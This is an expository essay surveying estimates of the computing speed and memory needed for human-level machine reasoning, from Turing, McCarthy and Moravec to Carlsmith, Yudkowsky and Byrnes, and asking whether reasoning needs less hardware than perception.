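# How much computing power and memory human-level reasoning needs, and whether thinking is cheaper than perception

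## What the claim says and how hardware needs are counted

Human-level reasoning, in a machine, means drawing conclusions, planning and solving problems about as well as a person does, starting from information already in words or symbols. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about how much computing hardware this takes since the field began. Alan Turing expected in 1950 that programming would be the main obstacle, and John McCarthy, who named the field, wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. McCarthy's student Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thought that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he wrote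 that most intelligence is unconscious and that it needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

Perception is the work of turning raw input, such as pixels or sound, into a usable description of the world. Early computers were decent at proving theorems but very bad at interpreting images, which suggested that thinking might need fewer computing resources than seeing.

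### Three claims that travel together

One claim is that no program could reason at a human level without some minimum amount of computation or memory. Hardly anyone would deny this, since a machine with ten bytes of memory could not hold a conversation. People disagree about how high the minimum is, with estimates ranging from an old home computer to a building full of processors.

A separate claim is that reasoning needs far less hardware than perception. This claim is relative, so it could be true even if both turned out to need a lot of hardware.

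Another claim is that the right rules, applied in the right order, matter more than the volume of data. This doesn't have to be a claim about hardware, because a few rules can generate an enormous search. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to process moves. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that they did this as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second.

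Sound rules can also be useless without knowledge. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, describes a medical diagnosis program that may prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The program needs everyday facts rather than better logic, but those facts take up memory, and Moravec thought using them would also require more speed than the computers of 1991 had, since each new fact can interact with all the others.

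### Enough is not the same as necessary

Most of the evidence on hardware comes from brains and programs that already work. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses a bridge to explain the limits of such evidence. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and knows of only one like it. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but the builder can't tell from it whether a cleverer design would stand with a fifth as many.

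A count of this kind estimates how much hardware is enough, given the right software. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required. He does record one possible way to estimate the minimum from the brain. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of the brain. For those tasks, the brain's figure would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognize such a task without already knowing the best possible method.

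A floor on hardware needs has to hold for every possible program, including those nobody has written. One way to establish a floor is to count the information a task requires. If a machine must correctly answer a million yes-or-no questions, and no rule derives any of the answers from the rest, it must hold about a million bits. Another way is to count the input. If the right response depends on every pixel of an image, the machine must at least read every pixel.

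The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* attempts to set a minimum memory requirement by counting information. It argues that fluent language should not fit on the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KiB of memory, enough for about 65,000 characters. A typical vocabulary is 20,000 words, and a plain list of just 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes without definitions. The conclusion is probably right, but the argument does not rule out compression, a gap the post partly acknowledges. A proof would have to show that no encoding could fit the words, their meanings and the grammar into 64 KiB.

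The same author rates the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with 8 MiB of memory, as probably safe, partly because people have had that much computing power for nearly half a century without producing a general intelligence. Programmers' failure to write such a program cannot establish a minimum hardware requirement, because the dispute is over whether one exists that nobody has found.

The size of the input is a better guide to the computing needs of vision than to those of reasoning. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalls that on a computer running one million instructions a second, a single image filled the memory and just scanning it took seconds, while human vision does much more elaborate work many times a second. No program can avoid processing the whole image if the task depends on all of it, but some tasks don't. The Stanford Cart, a camera-guided robot of the 1970s, followed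 a white line in real time by digitizing only a selected part of each picture, according to Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*. A logic problem, by contrast, may be only a few hundred characters long, so reading it takes almost no computation. This gives some support to the idea that perception has a higher minimum speed requirement than reasoning, but it leaves open how much work a reasoner must do after reading the problem and how much it must know beforehand.

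The distinction between a floor and a sufficient estimate matters for policies that would restrain dangerous AI by limiting computer chips. A limit set below the floor would hold, but one set just below somebody's sufficient estimate would fail as soon as somebody else wrote a more efficient program. The forum post's author is confident only about the extremes, the Commodore 64 and the ten largest supercomputers, which differ in speed by a factor of 2.4 trillion. Because people can link small machines together, the author would put the legal limit at least a thousand times below whatever level seemed safe.

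The minimum hardware needed for human-level reasoning also determines how much existing hardware could run a better algorithm at once. If the minimum is a supercomputer, a new method can spread only as fast as companies build supercomputers, but if it is one gaming card, the method could run within days on every such card already sold.

### Speed, memory and bandwidth

Earlier writers measure computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Later ones use FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert exactly because an instruction may move or compare numbers without doing arithmetic, and one instruction on a modern chip may do several operations.

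Whether a program will run depends on the machine's memory as well as its speed. The machine needs enough memory capacity, the amount of data it can hold, and enough memory bandwidth, the number of bytes its processor can fetch per second. Carlsmith gives his estimates in FLOP/s and warns that they assume an adequate supply of everything else. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every connection. Izhikevich instead had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step, which took extra computation. The minimum for one resource therefore depends on how much of the others the machine has.

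For example, a small language model might have 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. It writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and might write 20 tokens a second. For each token, it performs about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

- Speed: 7 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 operations × 20 tokens a second = 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.
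- Memory: 7 × 10⁹ parameters × 4 bits = 2.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.5 GB.
- Bandwidth: 3.5 GB × 20 tokens a second = 70 GB/s, because the processor fetches every parameter again for each token.

The memory figure assumes that each parameter takes up 4 bits after rounding. At 16 bits, the parameters would need four times as much memory and bandwidth. The calculations leave out the working memory that holds the conversation so far.

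Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, performs about 73 trillion operations a second and fetches about 1,000 GB a second. Its arithmetic would allow some 5,000 tokens a second from this model. Its bandwidth allows fewer than 290. So for a single user the FLOP/s figure, which most estimates quote, is a poor guide to what the card can do. (A server that answers many users together can use each fetched parameter for all of them, which restores some of the balance.)

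Applied to the machines whose speeds and memories appear in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, the same sums give the following.

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Arithmetic time per token | Does the 3.5 GB model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 25,000 | 64 KiB | 6.5 days | No, about 53,000 times too large |
| Cray-1 | 160 million | 8 MiB | 88 seconds | No, about 420 times too large |
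| Raspberry Pi 4B | 13.5 billion | 4 GiB | 1 second | Barely |
| RTX 4090 | 73 trillion | 24 GB | 0.0002 seconds | Yes |

A patient user could tolerate the Cray's speed. Its memory is the bigger problem, although a large disk would help but make the program even slower. These requirements apply to one particular model, and a different program might reason as well with less speed and memory.

All of this concerns running a finished system, and producing one takes far more computation. By the figures Carlsmith cites, ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images, uses about 10¹⁰ operations per image, while training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. In 1998, Moravec expected big computers at the factory to do the learning and robots with modest processors to carry copies of the result. Training, as Carlsmith describes it, turns computation and data into software that nobody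 would otherwise know how to write. Someone can therefore believe that reasoning will run on a small computer but that finding the program will take an enormous one.

### Which human level

Turing's test was about conversation. Carlsmith's examples of human tasks are closer to expert work: writing code that solves a complex software problem within an hour of reading the description, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, or getting a perfect score on new Putnam mathematics competition problems in six hours. Other people use "human-level reasoning" to mean original science, where the answer hasn't already been published.

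The hardware needed depends on what "human-level reasoning" means. Conversation needs broad knowledge and quick replies, while an expert problem may draw on a narrow set of facts and often allows hours for an answer. FLOP/s is a rate, so an estimate in FLOP/s makes sense only with a deadline. At one token a second, the Raspberry Pi in the table would be tediously slow in conversation, but in a week it could write about 600,000 tokens, plenty for a journal review if the model were good enough. Original science is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can list in advance what knowledge it will require. Someone who thinks an old desktop computer would be enough for theorem proving need not disagree with someone who expects to need a data center to match a great physicist.

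### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is called Moravec's paradox. He had seen the difference in the laboratory, and wrote in 1984 that the first systems to join a camera to a robot arm ran on more powerful computers than those that had already handled chess, geometry and calculus. With luck, these systems could sometimes find and grab a bright block on a dark table. By 1991 his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

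Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years survival depended on seeing and moving, and natural selection organized large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it inefficiently, so human performance is easy for a machine to beat. In the extreme case, arithmetic, he estimates that the brain uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. The same brain rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times faster than the early computers, which seemed powerful because people compared them with clerks doing sums.

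In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those tasks, the remaining ones will show the paradox almost automatically. This seems right as an objection to using the paradox for prediction, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower observation that computers of one era managed checkers and failed with blocks. One of Narayanan's examples fits Moravec's view of perception. Computer vision improved dramatically around 2012, using methods whose scientific basis researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s, and Narayanan attributes the delay to the wait for graphics processors.

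A more serious objection is that the paradox compares machines with people, so it does not show that reasoning needs little computation. A task that people do clumsily may still take a great deal of it. Moravec also did not class all reasoning as easy for machines. In 1991 he judged ordinary computers to be about level with people at chess and theorem proving and a million times less capable at perception and movement, and he put common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving in the second group. He had written in 1988 that reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Narayanan goes further and doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could learn without that support.

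On this view, a theorem prover needs little hardware because a person has already stated the theorem, while a machine that reasons about illnesses or kitchens must also store the supporting knowledge. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) granted that the sufficiency of existing hardware "can seem plausible for reasoning" but called it "preposterous for sensing". He thought a program that imitated the brain at a coarser scale would need less computing power but be harder to devise. He wrote that "we don't know" how small the most efficient program with human intelligence might be.

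## Arguments that early computers were already fast enough

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

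### Turing's estimate

Turing (1950) cited estimates of the brain's storage ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and leaned toward the low end. He believed that people use only a very small fraction of it for "the higher types of thinking" and that most of it probably holds visual impressions. He would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a blind opponent has no visual memories for the machine to match. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits, about twice what he thought the machine would need at most.

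A memory of 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes. The computer then running at Manchester stored about 165,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, which is 6,000 times less. Turing thought 10⁷ bits was feasible with the techniques of 1950, so even the best machine engineers could have built then would have had only a hundredth of the memory needed.

Turing thought it was probably unnecessary to make computers any faster. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he expected this margin to cover whatever speed the machine lost in other ways. He considered the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never threw anything away. That comes to about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, which is close to the size of the machine's store,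 so he seems to have pictured people filling the whole memory by hand. He wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and then teaching it.

The argument about speed is the weakest part of Turing's case. It compares one component with one nerve cell, but the brain has around 100 billion nerve cells working at the same time, while a computer of 1950 carried out one instruction at a time. Making each component a thousand times faster than a nerve cell makes up very little of that difference. Turing could have answered that most of the cells are used for seeing, but he gave no estimate of how many a typed conversation needs. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

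A year later he was clearer that memory was an obstacle. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) said that existing computers probably lacked the storage to imitate a brain, "though they may well have the speed". He thought the job would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, or one of the same size with a better way of storing information. He compared programming it to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write. Turing considered the shortage of paper only a technical or financial problem, and thought not knowing what to write was more fundamental.

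Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster who was then writing one of the first programs to play draughts, heard the talk and wrote to Turing that evening. He thought the Manchester machine might manage every stage of learning from a teacher, but wondered how much it could learn "before the storage became inadequate". This is a fair worry about the child program, because teaching saves the programmers work but the machine still has to store what it learns.

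### Choosing the next step

Turing also thought a good program would be better than a bad one at choosing the next step in an argument. A system of logic permits a very large number of valid steps at each point, and he wrote that the choice among them makes the difference "between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". Both reason soundly, but only the brilliant one makes progress. A teacher could give the machine some rules for choosing, such as to prefer a method that has proved quicker, and the machine could work out others from experience.

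A program that chooses its steps well can need far less computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof takes twelve steps and that ten steps are possible at each point. A program that tries everything may have to go through 10¹² sequences, which takes eleven and a half days at a million sequences a second. A program that can always narrow the ten steps to the best two has only 4,096 sequences to try, which takes four thousandths of a second at the same speed. To search all 10¹² sequences in that time, the first program would need a computer about 240 million times faster.

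This is probably the best reason to think that a slow machine could reason well, especially if Turing was right in 1948 that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search". The example leaves out what the program must know to choose. The rule "Prefer the quicker method" fits on one line, but a mathematician's sense of which earlier result will help with a new problem may draw on thousands of problems, and a machine would need memory to store them.

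McCarthy held for decades that the programs were at fault. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction for general readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He didn't say which computers he meant, and the Cray-1 of the mid-1970s was more than a hundred times faster than the machines in AI laboratories.

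He thought the missing ideas were about mechanisms of thought. In one of his examples, someone who hears about a bird assumes that it can fly, then drops the assumption on hearing that it is a penguin. Ordinary logic cannot do this, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion, and running it on a faster computer would not change that. Since the 1970s, researchers have devised forms of logic in which a program can draw a conclusion by default and later withdraw it.

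McCarthy went further, arguing that whenever people outperform computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of computation to keep up, the designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. Human players of chess and Go divide a position into parts, analyze the parts separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs looked at the whole board, and McCarthy said they made up for this with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in the case of Deep Blue. He expected that programmers who understood the human method would write equally good programs that computed far less. This is the reverse of what Richard Sutton later called the "bitter lesson" of AI research.

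Nobody knows how much computation the human player uses, which weakens this inference. A grandmaster consciously considers few positions, but choosing them may take an enormous amount of unconscious work. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, remarked in 2018 that playing chess much better than a person takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, finds this plausible, since a network of under 50 million parameters can probably do it and a honeybee has perhaps a billion connections between its nerve cells. If that's right, it is hard to argue that chess programs waste computation compared with a human brain. McCarthy's inference works better between two programs, because anyone can count their operations and see that the slower one lacks something.

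Christiano's remark supports the broader view that an activity can feel very demanding yet need little hardware. He also thought that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, though nobody knows how much better.

### Whether speed or knowledge held the field back

Moravec reached the opposite conclusion from McCarthy while studying under him. In the early 1970s he worked on stereo vision, in which a computer judges distance by comparing two views of a scene. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at about 1 MIPS, was "hugely insufficient" to do even this in real time. The task also needed far more memory.

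He first estimated roughly that matching the brain would take a trillion operations a second, a million times what he had. In 1974 he thought engineers might link a million single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and develop the programs on the machine as it grew. No one paid for this. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990, although they became much cheaper.

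Moravec's experience with the PDP-10 is good evidence about how much computing power seeing needs, but McCarthy could have accepted all of it and still believed that the machine was fast enough to think. Moravec's case about thought relied on his view that most thinking is unconscious and also needs a fast computer, and he had no comparable experiment to support it.

Moravec's 1998 paper argued that AI had improved at the pace of its hardware and had stalled when the hardware did. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that the paper's examples were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because progress in them seemed to depend on processor speed. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge still to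 be encoded. If they were right, there was no reason to expect faster computers to help with those problems.

Moravec answered that intelligence needs both speed and knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would make that knowledge quicker to acquire. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had 100 trillion operations a second, but he maintained that "under current circumstances" computer power determined the pace of progress. That is a weak answer, because a faster processor does not by itself give a program knowledge of kitchens or diseases. Language models have since made a better answer available. They acquire their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, which takes a great deal of computation, so a field can lack knowledge because it lacks computing power. However, this argument applies to producing the system, not to running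 it.

Hanson also objected that if progress depends on how fast a researcher's computer is, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need one. Cheaper special machines had disappointed him. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from the computer on his desk.

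He then worked through Hanson's proposal with a simple model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each has a 100 MIPS computer that costs the same. The price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The researchers' computers reach that speed in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and spends the savings on a $10 million machine for each, those machines reach it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could try enough designs in that time, because many advances depend on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets". So he did not think fast hardware would produce the program by itself. He agreed with Turing that finding the program would take a great deal of human work, but disagreed about whether people could find or run it on a slow machine.

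The physicist Włodzisław Duch was surprised by the paper's emphasis on speed. He cited the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government program of the 1980s to build computers for AI, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and judged that "not much came out of it". Duch thought speed was necessary but would not solve the problems of representing complex knowledge or time and space, or of building up common sense, which the Cyc project was trying to do by writing facts down.

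Moravec answered that most people in AI still underrated scale. He asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence, since a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. He estimated, by scaling up from the retina, that the computers used in AI had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of 100 million. He also pointed to robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across country by 1998.

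Duch's example bears more directly on reasoning than Moravec's, because the Fifth Generation project aimed at fast logical inference, while Moravec's robots needed to see and steer. Faster hardware may have helped the robots a lot but the logic machines very little. The project's disappointing results show that fast inference achieved little with the programs and knowledge available, not that its machines were fast enough for human-level reasoning. The mouse is also an imperfect test of scale, since a mouse's brain differs from a human one in more than size.

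Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, used Moravec's own figures to argue that the hardware for human-level AI already existed. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue was 3 million MIPS. The machine had 256 chess evaluators, and Clemmensen guessed that each would fit on a reprogrammable chip costing $20. For less than $6,000, an engineer could therefore add Deep Blue's power to a good desktop computer and use it for things other than chess. Human-level AI would then be "merely" a small matter of programming. Moravec said that he looked forward to seeing what such chips could do. However, 3 million MIPS is what a general-purpose computer would need to match Deep Blue at chess, and the same chips might save much less work on a task that does not break up into millions of small, identical calculations.

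### The 286 and the home computer of 1995

The lowest hardware estimate from a well-known writer on AI is more recent. In an online conversation about whether governments could control dangerous AI by controlling chips (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much improvement people could get out of existing hardware by working only on algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, answered that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He added that this intelligence might have less fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know".

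He would not be surprised if the most that people could eventually achieve without such help was to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, on a home computer from 1995. He didn't know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

Ngo asked what the view predicted about algorithmic efficiency, which had been measured to improve 44-fold over seven years. Yudkowsky replied that running a fixed algorithm more efficiently often matters far less than switching to a different one. His main example was neural networks, which for a long time had only a few layers because training failed on deeper ones, however large. Around 2006, a new way of setting the starting values made it possible to train deeper networks. Ngo was not convinced that there had been such a break, and thought that networks had improved fairly continuously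 over many decades.

Yudkowsky also rejected estimates that start from the brain. He argued that nobody would estimate a computer's electricity use from the brain's, because people know in detail how both use energy and can see that the two are barely related. He expected that anyone who knew how general intelligence works would find estimates of computation based on the brain just as poor. But he declined to give his own ideas about how it works because he thought publishing them would be dangerous if they were true, so readers cannot check them. Byrnes knows of no written justification for the claims about old computers.

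A comparison Byrnes draws from video games gives some support to the general point. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate its hardware perfectly struggled to run the games at full speed on a 3 gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less faithful imitations had run the same games well at 25 megahertz. Copying the brain's machinery could be similarly wasteful. But even the less faithful imitations needed a faster computer than the console, so the example gives no reason to expect a program to match the brain with a tiny fraction of its computation.

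In the most detailed objection to the 286, a critic on an internet forum imagined the fastest version of the chip, with 12.5 million clock cycles a second, trying to catch a ball thrown from ten to fifteen feet away. The camera takes gray images of 320 by 240 pixels, or 76,800 pixels each. To look for the ball, the program applies a simple filter that combines each pixel with its eight neighbors. For each pixel, this takes 9 multiplications at 13 cycles each and 9 additions at 7 cycles each.

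- Each pixel: (9 × 13) + (9 × 7) = 180 cycles, or 14.4 microseconds.
- Each image: 76,800 × 14.4 microseconds = about 1.1 seconds.
- Three images, to work out the ball's path: about 3.3 seconds.

By then the ball is on the floor. The critic thought this underestimated how long a 286 would take, because finding a ball in a real scene requires much more than one simple filter.

An engineer experienced in older computer-vision methods replied that nobody working with slow computers would filter every pixel. The program could begin by looking at one pixel in 16, leaving 4,800, which would take 0.07 seconds at the critic's rate. Once it has found the thrower or the ball, it can crop later images to a small rectangle, and a square of 40 by 40 pixels takes about 0.02 seconds. Cropping had once let the engineer speed up a program from 8 images a second, using the whole processor, to 30 images a second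 using 5 percent of it, a 75-fold reduction in processor time per image. Human eyes do something similar, since they see sharply only in a patch about one degree across.

The reply's sampling method removes most of the critic's 3.3 seconds, but it can miss the ball. If the camera takes in 60 degrees, a tennis ball fifteen feet away is four or five pixels wide, so it covers about one sampled pixel and sometimes none. The program would do better to look for the thrower's arm first, though a cluttered background could still make it fail. A 286 would see badly, but the arithmetic does not prove that it could never catch a ball.

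In any case, the ball tests perception and movement, and Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that motor control might suffer. A 286 that only answered typed questions, as in Turing's imitation game, would have no images to process.

Byrnes argues that limited memory is a problem for reasoning as well. A 286 can address at most 16 MB, so not even a superintelligence could store more information than that in it. He suspects that the world is too complicated for so little stored knowledge to support human-level abilities. He adds that the chip is probably too slow to compensate by working things out again whenever they are needed.

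More speed would make up for only some of the missing knowledge, because a program can rederive a theorem from a few rules but has to store or look up the capital of Mongolia. Turing's guess of 10⁹ bits for open-ended conversation would rule out the 286, whose 16 MB is less than a seventh of that. A home computer from 1995 does better, since its hard disk might hold several hundred megabytes, although it would read them slowly.

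Byrnes's estimates are far higher than Turing's. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information, then raised the limit to 100 GB after considering people with exceptional memories. He also gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent about three years improving the method. He kept the 75 percent figure when he raised the memory limit, but the card has only 24 GB of memory. His confidence therefore depends on the AGI needing far less than 100 GB, or on it fetching much of its knowledge from slower storage.

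He has little interest in settling the argument about 286s. About 130,000 of these cards had been sold when he wrote, apparently mostly to people with gaming computers. If one card is enough, he thinks governments could not control the technology without extraordinary surveillance, and it would make no practical difference if a much older computer were also enough.

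## Estimates scaled up from the eye and the brain

Nobody has written the program that Turing and McCarthy had in mind, so nobody can measure what hardware it needs. But the human brain can reason, and several researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do everything the brain does. Like the brick count for Carlsmith's bridge, their figures are estimates of what would be enough, which may be more than the minimum.

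### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did similar work. About a million nerve fibers run from the retina to the brain. Each carries information about one small patch of the image, mainly whether it contains an edge or something moving, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement at one point. In 1998, Moravec put these figures together:

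- One image: 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions.
- Ten images a second: 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The whole brain, about 100,000 times as large as the retina: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The 100 instructions came from experience with real programs. Moravec (1976) had reported in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that the PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to apply one simple filter to a 256 by 256 pixel picture. At a million instructions a second, that is about 150 instructions per pixel.

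Scaling up from the retina to the brain is much less certain. Moravec's figure for the whole brain rose a hundredfold in about 25 years because he kept changing how he calculated it. He later recalled that in the early 1970s he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits and got roughly 10¹² operations a second. In the mid-1980s he worked out the billion operations a second for the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons (nerve cells), and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

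Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is highly optimized, repeats the same circuit many times, and has to be flat to work. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing in the same space.

Sandberg also preferred counting neurons to measuring volume. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, but this seems to be a slip, since a multiplier smaller than Moravec's would lower the estimate. In a second calculation, he divided the cortex into about 10⁸ groups of neurons, each linked to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, matching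 the cortex would take 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's total.

Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another part of the brain if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per cubic millimeter rather than per cell. The retina has to be thin enough to let light through. He thought this might have forced it to pack in more computation than other tissue, making his estimate for the brain too high, or might have ruled out better designs, making the estimate too low. His one outside check was that Deep Blue had matched Kasparov with a thirtieth of the computing power he assigned to a brain.

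Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second works out to 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate therefore applies only to very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Programmers had found such methods for detecting edges, but nobody knew whether equally efficient ones existed for the rest of the brain.

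McCarthy thought this approach missed the main difficulty. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he doubted that the AI ideas of 1976 were sure to produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, on a computer a billion times faster, which was a thousand times the speed Moravec was asking for. The objection is fair, but it concerns whether people can write the program, while Moravec was estimating the computer needed to run it.

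### Counting signals between neurons

Joseph Carlsmith prepared the most thorough estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He summarizes his main method in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020). Neurons send electrical pulses called spikes to other neurons through connections called synapses. The method is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and assign a number of arithmetic operations to each arrival.

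- Arrivals: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second.
- Arithmetic: 1 to 100 operations per arrival = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Adding a synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron takes one operation, and allowing 100 leaves room for more complicated effects. A program must also work out when each neuron fires. Published models of this use between 100 and a million operations per second for each neuron, so 10¹¹ neurons again need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

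Carlsmith thinks the computation needed to model how learning changes the synapses would probably fall within the same range. Some changes involved in learning are very rare. Adult humans seem to grow at most a few hundred new neurons a day, so a program could use a lot of computation on each one without adding much to the total. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little because most are slower or less precise than spikes.

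Synapse-based estimates depend heavily on counting computation only when a spike arrives. A typical synapse goes a second or more between spikes. A program that had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

One of Carlsmith's three other methods is a broader version of Moravec's, which takes the computing power needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. The retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate motion and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, since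 the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

Carlsmith did the same with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ a second at the human rate of about ten pictures a second. In his middle case, he supposes that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as many operations, and that the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, which is between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the whole brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls the assumptions "very made-up", but the result suggests that his main range is not much too low.

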